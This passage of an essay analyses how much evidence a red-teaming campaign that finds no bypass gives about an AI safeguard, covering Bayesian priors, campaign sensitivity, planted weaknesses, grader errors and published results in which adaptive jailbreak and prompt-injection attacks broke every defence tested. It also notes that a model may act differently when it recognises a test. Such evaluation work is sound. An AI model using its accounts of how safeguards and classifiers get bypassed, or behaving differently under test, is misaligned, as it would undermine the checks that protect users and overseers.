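
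and its average is a/(a + b). A large b puts most of the probability on low values of p. If a is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero.

A clean run of n attempts has probability (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this probability, then rescales the result so that the total is 1. Before rescaling, the product is

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) × (1 − p)^n = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

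which has the form of a Beta(a, b + n) density. Each clean trial adds one to b. Only a bypass would add to a, so after a clean run of any length, a still has the value that someone chose before the test.

The table shows how four priors change after 100 trials with no bypass. The 95% limit is the value below which p lies with 95% probability, for someone who holds that prior.

| Prior | Average p before | 95% limit before | Average p after | 95% limit after |
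|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 95% | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 99.4% | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| Pessimistic, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 23% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

The uniform prior treats all values of p as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives consistent results whether someone works with p or another scale, such as odds. The other two illustrate what a confident developer and a sceptical outsider might believe.

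The optimistic prior gives by far the lowest limit, but the test only lowered that limit from 0.30% to 0.27%. A developer who published only the 0.27% figure would be crediting the red team with a result that came almost entirely from the developer's own opinion.

More testing shrinks some of these differences. After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.030% for the uniform prior and 0.027% for the optimistic one, so the elevenfold difference between them has nearly disappeared. The Jeffreys limit is 0.019%, still about a third lower than the uniform limit. More clean trials won't remove that difference, because the two priors have different values of a, which clean trials never change.

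### Laplace's estimate

Under the uniform prior, the average of p after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 102 for n = 100. This is also the probability that the next attempt will succeed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the formula and applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for 5,000 years. He added that the chance should be much higher for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

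Laplace's estimate is more sensible than an observed rate of 0%, and for large n it is about a third of the 95% limit. But it relies on a uniform prior, which is a much stronger assumption than it appears. Red teamers made about 114 attempts an hour on the safeguard for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone with a uniform prior on the chance per attempt would have been 99% sure that the red teamers would find a bypass in the first hour. Few people who had seen earlier campaigns would have expected one that soon.

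### A prior that gives no answer

The prior with a = 0 and b = 0 is named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It appeals to people who want the estimate to depend only on the data, because the posterior average equals the observed bypass rate whenever the data contain both bypasses and failed attempts.

The Haldane prior, which is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), gives no valid posterior when red teaming finds no bypass in n attempts. The posterior density would be proportional to (1 − p)^(n−1)/p, and the area under that curve is infinite. Near zero, the range from one in a million to one in 100,000 contributes about as much area as the range from one in 10 million to one in a million, and so does every tenfold range below that. No rescaling can therefore make the total area equal 1, as a probability distribution requires.

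Using a small positive a avoids the infinity but doesn't give a trustworthy answer. After 100 clean trials, a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives a 95% limit of 0.58%, and a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives 0.0034%, which is 170 times lower from the same test results. Another way to avoid the infinity is to spread the prior probability evenly over orders of magnitude of p, down to some smallest possible value. The limit is then about 1% if that value is one in 10,000, and 0.36% if it is one in a billion.

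### Allowing for the possibility that no bypass exists

All of these Beta priors give zero probability to p being exactly zero. Anyone who holds one is certain from the start that a long enough series of attempts will succeed, and stays certain however many attempts fail. Someone who thinks the safeguard might have no bypass at all needs a prior with a point mass at p = 0, which is a separate lump of probability on that exact value.

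Let w be the prior probability that no bypass exists. If none exists, a clean run is certain. If one exists, the probability of a clean run is the average of (1 − p)^n over the possible values of p, weighted by their plausibility. Call this average M. The total probability of a clean run is then w + (1 − w)M, and by Bayes' rule

P(none exists | no success) = w / (w + (1 − w)M)

M is also one minus the campaign's sensitivity, the chance that the campaign would find a bypass if one existed. The smaller M is, the more a clean run supports the hypothesis that no bypass exists. Kaur's argument that a clean test provides little evidence about whether a model can ever produce a harmful response applies when M is close to 1.

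For a Beta(1, b) prior on p, M is b/(b + n). Suppose w is 7%, a figure that would have to come from the record of similar safeguards, and n is 100. With a uniform prior on p, b is 1 and M is 1/101. The probability that no bypass exists is then

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93/101) = 88%

With a Beta(1, 9999) prior, which has an average p of one in 10,000, M is 9,999/10,099, or 0.990. The probability is then

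0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.990) = 7.1%

The two people agree on the data, the formula and w, and disagree only about how hard a bypass would be to find if one existed. Under the uniform prior, there is only a 0.1% chance that an existing bypass would work less than once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 failures are very unlikely if a bypass exists. Under the other prior, 100 failures are likely whether or not a bypass exists.

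The same disagreement affects the result of a much larger campaign, the 198,000 attempts on the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard. The table uses w = 7% throughout and generously counts every attempt as an independent trial.

| Prior on p if a bypass exists | Average p | Probability that none exists after 100 clean trials | After 198,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 88% | over 99.99% |
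| Beta(1, 99) | 1 in 100 | 13% | 99.3% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 1 in 10,000 | 7.1% | 61% |
| Beta(1, 999999) | 1 in a million | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The choice of w matters too, but over a plausible range it can matter less than the prior on p. With the Beta(1, 9999) prior, 100 clean trials leave a w of 1% or 50% almost unchanged. With the uniform prior, the same trials raise a w of 1% to 51% and a w of 50% to 99%.

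Clean trials do little to correct a mistaken prior on small values of p. The chance of 100 clean trials is 100% if p is zero, 99.99% if p is one in a million and 99% if p is one in 10,000, so the data barely change the relative plausibility of these values. Clean trials can, however, count against a prior that makes easy bypasses likely. Someone who gave equal weight to the uniform and Beta(1, 9999) priors would get a 13% probability that no bypass exists, much closer to 7% than to 88%, because the clean run is evidence against the uniform prior.

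People can also claim to start with no opinion about p and still reach different answers, because a uniform prior means different things for different units. With a uniform prior on the chance per attempt, the result of the Sonnet 4.5 campaign raises the probability that no bypass exists from 7% to over 99.99%. With a uniform prior on the chance per hour, it raises the probability to 99.2%, and with one on the chance per campaign, to only 13%.

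The formula also doesn't distinguish "no bypass exists" from "no attempt of this kind can succeed", because p is zero in both cases. If a bypass exists that only a different type of attacker could find, the clean trials still count as evidence that no bypass exists.

### Similar forecasts for a day, opposite ones for a year

The uniform and Beta(1, 9999) priors, each combined with a w of 7%, give similar forecasts for a short period. After 100 clean trials, the probability that the next 100 will also be clean is 94% under the first and 99% under the second. The forecast is higher under the Beta(1, 9999) prior, even though someone with that prior is almost sure that a bypass exists, because they expect it to be very hard to find.

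For the next million attempts, the probability of no bypass is 88% under the first prior and 8% under the second. A developer can use either prior to predict whether the safeguard will last through a small trial, but the prediction for a year of heavy attack depends almost entirely on the prior.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the point mass to argue about long-lived systems. The probability that a system survives any number of trials is at least the probability that it has no faults. They propose this as an explanation of how aircraft software certification works. The checks in the DO-178C standard can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion, but they might justify 99% confidence that the software has no dangerous fault. That would give at least 99% confidence that a fleet will never have a dangerous software failure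 in its lifetime.

The argument helps much less with safeguards. Anthropic says that no defence is perfectly robust, which would put w close to zero. If w is 7%, the guaranteed chance of surviving a very long attack is also 7%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When the answer depends on details of the prior that nobody can justify, one response is to stop specifying them. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed this idea, which they call conservative Bayesian inference, for safety-critical software such as the protection systems of nuclear reactors. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, for example "I am 80% confident that p is below one in 1,000." Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The assessor finds the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test and reports that answer.

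Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem of this kind for an upper bound on p. Suppose the assessor's only belief is that p is at most ε with probability θ. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that p is at most some higher value c must be at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − c)^n]

The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because that is the acceptable value least likely to produce a clean run. It puts the remaining probability just above c, because that is the unacceptable value most likely to produce one. It puts nothing in between, since values between ε and c would support the claim. (The full theorem also covers tests with failures and a smallest possible p.)

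For example, suppose a developer believes with probability θ that p is at most 0.1% and wants to be 95% confident that p is at most 1%. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives the number of clean trials the developer needs.

| Method | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Worst case, θ = 90% | 83 |
| Worst case, θ = 50% | 326 |
| Worst case, θ = 10% | 569 |
| Uniform prior | 298 |
| Classical bound | 299 |

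A worst-case method can therefore require less testing than the classical one if the assessor has good reason to be confident beforehand. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. Their worst-case method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

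No amount of clean testing can support a bound below ε. The assessor has given no reason to favor values below ε over ε itself, so the worst case always puts all of the probability θ at ε. If θ is 95%, the assessor can claim the bound ε with 95% confidence without any test. Readers of a conservative Bayesian bound should therefore ask what evidence supports θ.

### The worst case when the claim is that no bypass exists

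The method gives much weaker results for the claim that p is zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, consider an assessor who states only w and the probability x that p is above some value y. The lowest posterior probability that p is zero is then

w / (1 − x + x(1 − y)^n)

Suppose the prior puts a 7% probability (w) on the safeguard having no bypass and a 50% probability on p being above 1%. In the worst case, 100 clean trials raise the 7% to 10%, and an infinite number would raise it only to 14%. The remaining 43% of the prior is on values of p between zero and 1%, and in the worst case these are so close to zero that no test can distinguish them from zero.

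The same researchers call this result disappointing, but they argue that a reasonable assessor would rule out some of these priors before the test, including any that concentrate probability at a single value other than zero. In one example, the assessor starts with a 50% probability of perfection and a 5% probability that p is above one in 1,000. After 10,000 clean trials, the probability of perfection is 53% in the worst case over all priors that fit those two starting probabilities. The worst case rises to 84% if the assessor accepts only smooth Beta curves with a single peak for the non-zero values.

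That restriction seems harder to defend for an AI safeguard. It rules out Beta curves whose density becomes infinite near zero, yet many developers expect that a bypass exists but is extremely hard to find. If the assessor allows for that, the answer moves back toward 53%.

### Which prior is the cautious one?

A prior that looks pessimistic before a test can make a clean result far too reassuring. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) uses the uniform prior as its main example and calls that prior's apparent caution "deceptive". A uniform prior on the failure probability p implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average. A few clean trials almost rule out a system that bad, so confidence rises very fast.

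Their worst-case result shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose someone states only that w is 7%. After 100 clean trials, the worst prior gives a 42% chance that the next 100 will also be clean, compared with 94% if p is uniform when a bypass exists. This prior puts the other 93% of the probability at a p of about 1.6%, which is low enough that 100 trials are fairly often clean and high enough that a bypass is likely in the next 100.

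The worst prior depends on the forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the worst prior for one question to answer another, because the result may be too optimistic. An assessor who wants a bound on p, a forecast for the next month, and a probability that no bypass exists has to run three separate calculations.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a claim can depend on the shape of a uniform prior. With that prior, software needs 4,602 clean trials to support a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and let the shape within each range vary. In the worst case, the same claim needs 46,861 clean trials. Assuming the uniform shape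 within those ranges therefore reduces the number of trials needed by about 90%, but it is hard to imagine what evidence about a safeguard would justify that assumption.

The method still requires judgement. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of extremely low failure rates need partial priors that strongly influence the result. They also cite earlier work in which small departures from independence between trials had a significant effect, and a red team's attempts are far from independent. However, the assessor has to defend only two or three stated beliefs instead of a full prior distribution, and readers can see which beliefs the result depends on.

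Researchers are extending the method to systems that change or operate in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars in which a limited early deployment provides the evidence for a larger one. This version would be harder to apply to a safeguard, because a larger deployment may attract more skilled attackers.

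### When Bayesian and classical answers agree

With a uniform prior and no bypasses in n trials, the Bayesian 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the classical bound for n + 1 trials. For 100 trials, the Bayesian limit is 2.92% and the classical bound is 2.95%, and the difference soon becomes too small to matter as n grows. They agree this closely because the prior is uniform, so the agreement doesn't show that the classical bound can be read as a probability for p without assumptions.

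The methods also tend to agree when the data include several bypasses. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the 95% upper limit is 1.69% with a uniform prior and 1.63% with the Jeffreys prior, a difference of about 4%. The classical one-sided bound is also 1.69%. When none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, the Jeffreys limit is about 36% lower than the uniform one. The prior matters more with no successes because the data then show only that p is probably not much above 1/n, rather than roughly where it lies.

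The Bayesian and classical answers differ when the prior reflects strong beliefs about values of p around 1/n or lower. After 100 clean trials, a developer with the optimistic Beta(1, 999) prior would report a limit of 0.27%, about a tenth of the classical bound. A sceptic with the Beta(2, 18) prior would report 3.9%, which is above the classical bound.

The classical bound does not address whether any bypass exists, so there is no classical answer to compare with the Bayesian one. Every run that finds no bypass is compatible with p = 0, but the bound does not assign a probability to p = 0. A developer who claims that a safeguard probably has no bypass is therefore relying on a prior, whether or not they state it.

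## Would the campaign have found a bypass if there was one?

Campaign sensitivity is the probability that a campaign finds a bypass, given that the safeguard has one. Two people can disagree about whether a bypass exists after the same 100 failed attempts because they assume different sensitivities. A uniform prior on the bypass probability implies that 100 attempts would find an existing bypass 99% of the time, while a Beta(1, 9999) prior implies 1%. Instead of assuming a sensitivity through the choice of prior, a developer can try to measure it.

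By Bayes' rule, a clean result from a campaign with sensitivity s multiplies the odds that a bypass exists by 1 − s. The table applies this to someone who starts out 7% confident that no bypass exists.

| Campaign sensitivity | Clean result divides the odds of a bypass by | Probability that none exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7% |
| 50% | 2 | 13% |
| 75% | 4 | 23% |
| 90% | 10 | 43% |
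| 99% | 100 | 88% |

If the sensitivity is zero, finding no bypass is no evidence about the safeguard, because the team would have found none whether or not one existed. Someone who doesn't know the sensitivity can't tell which row of the table applies.

A team's sensitivity depends on the kind of bypass, so any claim about sensitivity has to be about a particular kind. For example, a team might find nearly every bypass that takes a skilled person a day to find, but almost none that take a month of automated search.

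### A bounty programme that missed universal jailbreaks

The clearest published case is Anthropic's two-stage system for Claude Opus 4, in which a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries. They found five high-risk vulnerabilities, which took 33 hours each on average, but no attack that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

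The footnote qualifies the sentence about answering every question, so it most naturally means that the experts found jailbreaks that did this, which the programme had failed to do. But the footnote doesn't give the number of questions answered, and elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions. By that definition, the programme had found five itself.

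It also doesn't report how many hours, queries or experts the programme used, which makes the miss hard to explain. A longer programme would have had a higher sensitivity if this one stopped too early, but more of the same work might have found nothing if the participants lacked the right tools.

The later campaign against the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same protocol and also found no attack that answered all eight questions, with about a third as many attempts. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which may mean the production system is stronger, but even at the two-stage system's rate, a campaign of that size would find one or none about 48% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations, including UK AISI, for attacking "various versions" of the system, but don't say whether any of them attacked the production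 system.

Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000 before both campaigns. The higher reward should have made them more likely to find any bypass that existed, by attracting more skilled effort, but the paper doesn't measure how much more likely.

### When a red team can break everything

An acceptable safeguard may still have bypasses, so a strong team will sometimes break it. High sensitivity is therefore not enough when the question is whether a safeguard is acceptable, rather than whether it has any bypass. Kaur instead compares q₁, the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, with q₀, its chance against an acceptable one. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

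If both chances are 90%, the ratio is 1 and the clean result provides no evidence, because the team breaks nine systems in ten whether they are safe or not. If q₀ is 85% instead, one failure to break the system cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent failures cut them by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than the factor of nine from a single failure when q₀ is 10%.

A team's record of successful attacks doesn't reveal this problem, because the team looks equally impressive in all three cases. Kaur thinks q₀ is harder to estimate than q₁, since someone has to find acceptable systems and see how often the team breaks them anyway. If only an upper limit on q₀ is available, using it gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

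### Planting a weakness

Medical laboratories check a test with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. A red team's positive control is a system with a known weakness. The team attacks it without knowing the weakness, using the same time, tools and rewards as in the real campaign. Kaur argues that without such a control, nobody can judge how strong the evidence is when a red team finds no bypass. She says that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but that almost none publish how often their red teams succeed against these models.

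Suppose a team attacks ten systems, each with one planted weakness, and finds all ten. If it finds each one independently with probability s, the chance of a perfect score is s^10. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lower bound:

s = 0.05^(1/10) = 74%

The zero-failure bound applies here too, with missed weaknesses counted in place of bypasses. If the team misses none of ten planted weaknesses, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, which would make its sensitivity 74%. At that sensitivity, a clean result on the real system divides the odds of a bypass by just under four. To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, the team would have to find all of 29 planted weaknesses, and to show at least 95%, all of 59. If it missed one of the original ten, the lower bound on its sensitivity would fall to 61%.

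Ten controls as large as the Sonnet 4.5 campaign would take more than 17,000 hours. Planting all ten weaknesses in one system would take less time, but finding one might help the team find the rest, in which case ten finds would count as fewer than ten independent trials.

Researchers have used planted weaknesses to test attacks on image classifiers. These attacks search for adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) took 13 published defences and retrained only the final layer of each defended classifier, so that an adversarial example was certain to exist near every image they tested. They then reran the attack originally used as evidence for the defence.

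For 11 of the 13 defences, the original attack was too weak to pass. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 with better attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger ones. Earlier written advice had not prevented such errors. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that 13 defences published after evaluation guidelines came out were again less robust than claimed.

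Two details of the method would also apply to AI safeguards. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a random search alongside each attack, with about the same number of tries, to measure how hard the planted examples were to find. Passing a control that random guessing can also pass is weak evidence of a red team's skill. They also added a separate test for defences with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, because an attack could pass the ordinary test while ignoring the detector. Similarly, a red team that bypasses a model's refusal training with the classifiers switched off hasn't shown that it can bypass the classifiers.

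Passing a control doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. The 74% applies to weaknesses like the planted ones, and a developer can plant only the kinds it knows about. Kaur lists this among the limitations of her framework. She adds that the measured sensitivity could be too high if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Old safeguards with known bypasses make more realistic controls. Anthropic's bounty programme found four universal jailbreaks in the previous-generation classifiers, in an average of 27 hours each by the finders' estimates. It found one in the system that reads question and answer together, in 100 hours. Counting the two-stage system as a miss, the programme succeeded on two of three systems known to have a universal jailbreak, which would put the lower bound on its sensitivity at 14%. That is too generous, because the first two systems are known to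 have a bypass partly through the programme's own successes, and a system that had a bypass nobody found would be left out of the count.

The experts' jailbreaks of the two-stage system would make a better control. Anthropic could give that system to new participants who hadn't seen the jailbreaks, and count how many independent teams found one. This would measure how often teams find a kind of bypass that an earlier campaign had missed.

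### Three methods from software testing and ecology

Error seeding uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an engineer hides 20 faults in a program, and testers find 15 of them along with six real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have also found about three quarters of the real ones, so the program had about eight real faults, and about two are left.

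If the testers find no real faults, the same calculation estimates that there were none, however many planted faults they found. This repeats the mistake of treating an observed rate of 0% as the true rate. The share of planted faults they found is still useful as an estimate of their chance of finding a real one. If that chance is 75% and they find or miss each fault independently, they would miss a single real fault 25% of the time, both of two faults 6% of the time and all of three faults 1.6% of the time. Finding none therefore makes three or more faults unlikely.

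A developer that doesn't want to plant bypasses can estimate sensitivity by comparing what independent teams find. Suppose one team finds eight bypasses, another finds six, and four appear on both lists. The first team found four of the second team's six, which suggests its sensitivity is about two thirds for each bypass. Its eight would then be about two thirds of the total, which gives 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together the teams found ten, so about two remain. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. Software researchers have long applied it to code inspections, and *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), a paper on defects that testers never found, cites a review of ten years of that work.

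The method assumes that a bypass found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy bypasses, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate of how many remain is too low. If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. There may have been no bypass to find, or both teams may have missed one.

If only one team finds weaknesses, they can be used like planted ones to estimate the other team's sensitivity. The outside experts found at least two universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, and the bounty programme found none. If those two jailbreaks gave the programme two independent chances to find one, the 95% upper bound on its sensitivity to such jailbreaks would be 78%. If both used the same underlying method, they count as one chance and the bound is 95%.

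Good-Turing estimation needs only one team. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It treats the program's behaviours as species and each input as a sample. For example, if a million inputs produce 50 behaviours exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a new one. When fuzzing has exposed no error, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this chance as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. An input that exposed an error would also produce a new behaviour,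 so the first chance can't be lower than the second.

The Good-Turing estimate is uninformative if a red team counts only kinds of bypass, because when there are no bypasses, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. The team would have to sort all its attempts into kinds, for instance by how the safeguard responded. Suppose that 30 kinds of response had appeared exactly once in the 198,000 attempts on the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard. The estimated chance of a new kind on the next attempt would be 1 in 6,600, which is a much weaker limit on the chance of a bypass than the 1 in 66,000 from the rule of three. Good-Turing gives a lower figure than the rule of three only if fewer than three kinds have appeared exactly once.

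The estimate would mainly help a red team decide when to stop. If new kinds of response are still appearing, the search hasn't covered what the team's own methods can reach. The estimate assumes that the next attempt comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it wouldn't have predicted what experts with automated tools could do.

### Graders that miss a success

A fuzzer can often detect a failure automatically because the program crashes. A red team needs a grader to recognise a bypass, so its sensitivity is the chance that the team produces a bypass multiplied by the chance that the grader recognises it.

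Grading can go wrong when the grader refuses to grade a response, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They attacked two small open-weight models, alone and behind various safeguards, and used a language model to grade the responses. The grader refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 responses. Those 240 were not refusals by the attacked models, and they were about as long as the responses it graded. A grader from a different developer graded all 240 and judged 167 of them (70%) to be real breaches.

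Many testing tools would have recorded all 240 as failed attacks. In this study, that would have lowered the strongest attack's measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every safeguard except one, which blocked almost everything before it reached the grader. On the unprotected model, for example, the rate would have been 66% instead of 74%, a loss of about one success in nine.

*Agentic Security* describes the same error in general terms. If a grader recognises 90% of the successes it can grade, but can't grade 11% of all successes, it catches only about 80% of them. *Agentic Security* predicts that the error will be worst for the most severe findings, because an attack that is working is more likely to produce a response that is blocked by the provider, cut short, or hedged while partly complying. It recommends recording these attempts as "unscoreable" instead of as failures.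 If a report listed no bypasses in 1,000 attempts, 30 of them unscoreable, readers would at least know that those 30 might include a bypass.

Automated graders also miss some breaches in the responses they grade. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one of the two researchers labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated grades. The researcher counted 494 breaches, of which the grader had caught 342, or 69%. The sample deliberately included many of the hardest cases, so the figure for ordinary responses is probably higher. The 69% also depends on one person's judgement of what counts as a breach.

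Adding a second grader to remove false alarms also causes more real successes to be missed. In an example from *Agentic Security*, a grader that catches 90% of successes passes its positives to another that catches 85%. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, the share of reported successes that are real rises from 14% to 57%, but the share of real successes caught falls from 90% to 77%. The second grader is therefore useful when a team has too many reports to read, but it's a bad choice if the team wants to claim it found nothing.

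A strict definition of a bypass makes this problem worse. Suppose an attack answers all eight target questions, and the grader has a 90% chance of crediting each answer, independently of the others. The grader will credit all eight answers only 43% of the time, but at least six of them 96% of the time. The campaign would then record most universal jailbreaks as high-risk vulnerabilities. Anthropic's graders seem to give too much credit more often than too little, and a participant with $35,000 at stake has good reason to dispute a low mark. Even so, a person should reread the near misses, such as the five from the two-stage campaign, before a developer reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

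## Should the record of broken defences set the prior?

The earlier examples start from a 7% chance that a safeguard has no bypass, a figure derived from a count of broken defences. In October 2025, researchers reported breaking all 12 of the published language model defences they attacked. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that count, which gives a 13 in 14 chance that the next defence has a bypass and a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, that it has none. Whether a developer should start from this figure depends on whether those 12 defences are the right reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to make the starting estimate for a new one.

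### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The record begins with defences against adversarial examples, such as images altered to make a classifier err. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods of detecting these images, from the first seven papers to propose any, and evaded all ten. Two of the detectors caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attack ignored the detector, but an attack that took the detector into account succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger. Five of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

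*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who knows the whole system. Seven looked strong because they disrupted the calculation that attack software uses to improve its attempts. Athalye and colleagues overcame six of these completely and one partly. The better known of the other two was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. Attacks on it often succeeded, but not often enough to contradict its designers' claims.

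Designers then began to test their defences against adaptive attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences and bypassed all of them with known tools. In most cases, the defended classifier did no better under attack than a baseline model. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The designers had run their own adaptive tests, but these were too weak to find the bypasses that Tramèr's team found.

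### Language models

The 12 of 12 figure comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences that let as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list succeed failed more than 95% of the time against an attack that adapted to them. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time. In a competition the researchers ran with more than 500 participants, the participants together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

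Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten aim to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for its user. The attacker's problem is similar in both cases, but a prompt injection defence protects the user from a third party, while a misuse safeguard has to stop the user.

Earlier that year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had broken all eight prompt injection defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their attacks succeeded against each defence in more than half of 100 test cases. They used two small open models and gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence.

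Developers now usually combine several safeguards. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built and attacked such a system, with one classifier screening the inputs to an open model and another screening its outputs. Standard attacks never succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous requests. An attack designed for layered systems succeeded on 71% of them, and a version developed without access to the target succeeded on 33%. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a time-limited red-team exercise could severely overestimate how secure such a system is.

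The same happened to a defence called JBShield. Its designers reported a 0% success rate for some attacks, including one modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a different attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against its detector and up to 30.7% of the time against the full system. They then proposed a replacement defence. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing, but the record of broken defences gives little reason to rely on designers' tests of their own defences.

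The broadest claim about commercial systems comes from AISI, which has tested the safeguards of leading AI companies for two years. It says it has jailbroken every model it has tested.

| Survey | Defences broken | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 of 10 | From the first seven papers on detection |
| Athalye and colleagues | 7 of 9, one of them partly | All at one conference that met stated criteria |
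| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 of 13 | From three conferences, one for each idea |
| Zhan and colleagues | 8 of 8 | A "representative and practical subset" |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 of 12 | To cover a wide range of techniques |

### From 12 broken defences to a posterior

If the prior probability of a bypass is 13/14 and a red-teaming campaign finds none, the chance that one exists is 87% if the campaign's sensitivity is 50%, 57% if it is 90%, and 12% if it is 99%.

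Someone who ignored the record and started from even odds would put the chance of a bypass at 9% after the campaign with 90% sensitivity found none. The developer would need a campaign with 99.2% sensitivity to reach 9% from the 13/14 prior. To demonstrate that sensitivity at 95% confidence, the campaign would have to find every one of 388 planted weaknesses.

The 13/14 also depends on the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule. The Jeffreys prior gives 96% instead of 93%, and raises the posterior after the 90% campaign from 57% to 71%. The sample is also small. With no survivors among 12 defences, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 22% for the share of such defences that have no bypass.

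### Reasons to start from the record

The record deserves to be taken seriously mainly because it has stayed much the same while the defences and the tests changed. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke use four different approaches: instructions in the prompt, extra training, separate filters, and secret signals. The 13 from 2020 were also diverse, and their designers knew about the earlier failures. A developer who expects a new safeguard to do better needs to explain what is different about it.

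Another reason to expect failures is that an attacker needs only one method that the defender hasn't stopped. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, notes that the result of any test therefore depends on the attacker's resources. It describes current models' robustness to strong attacks as "bounded rather than absolute".

The 
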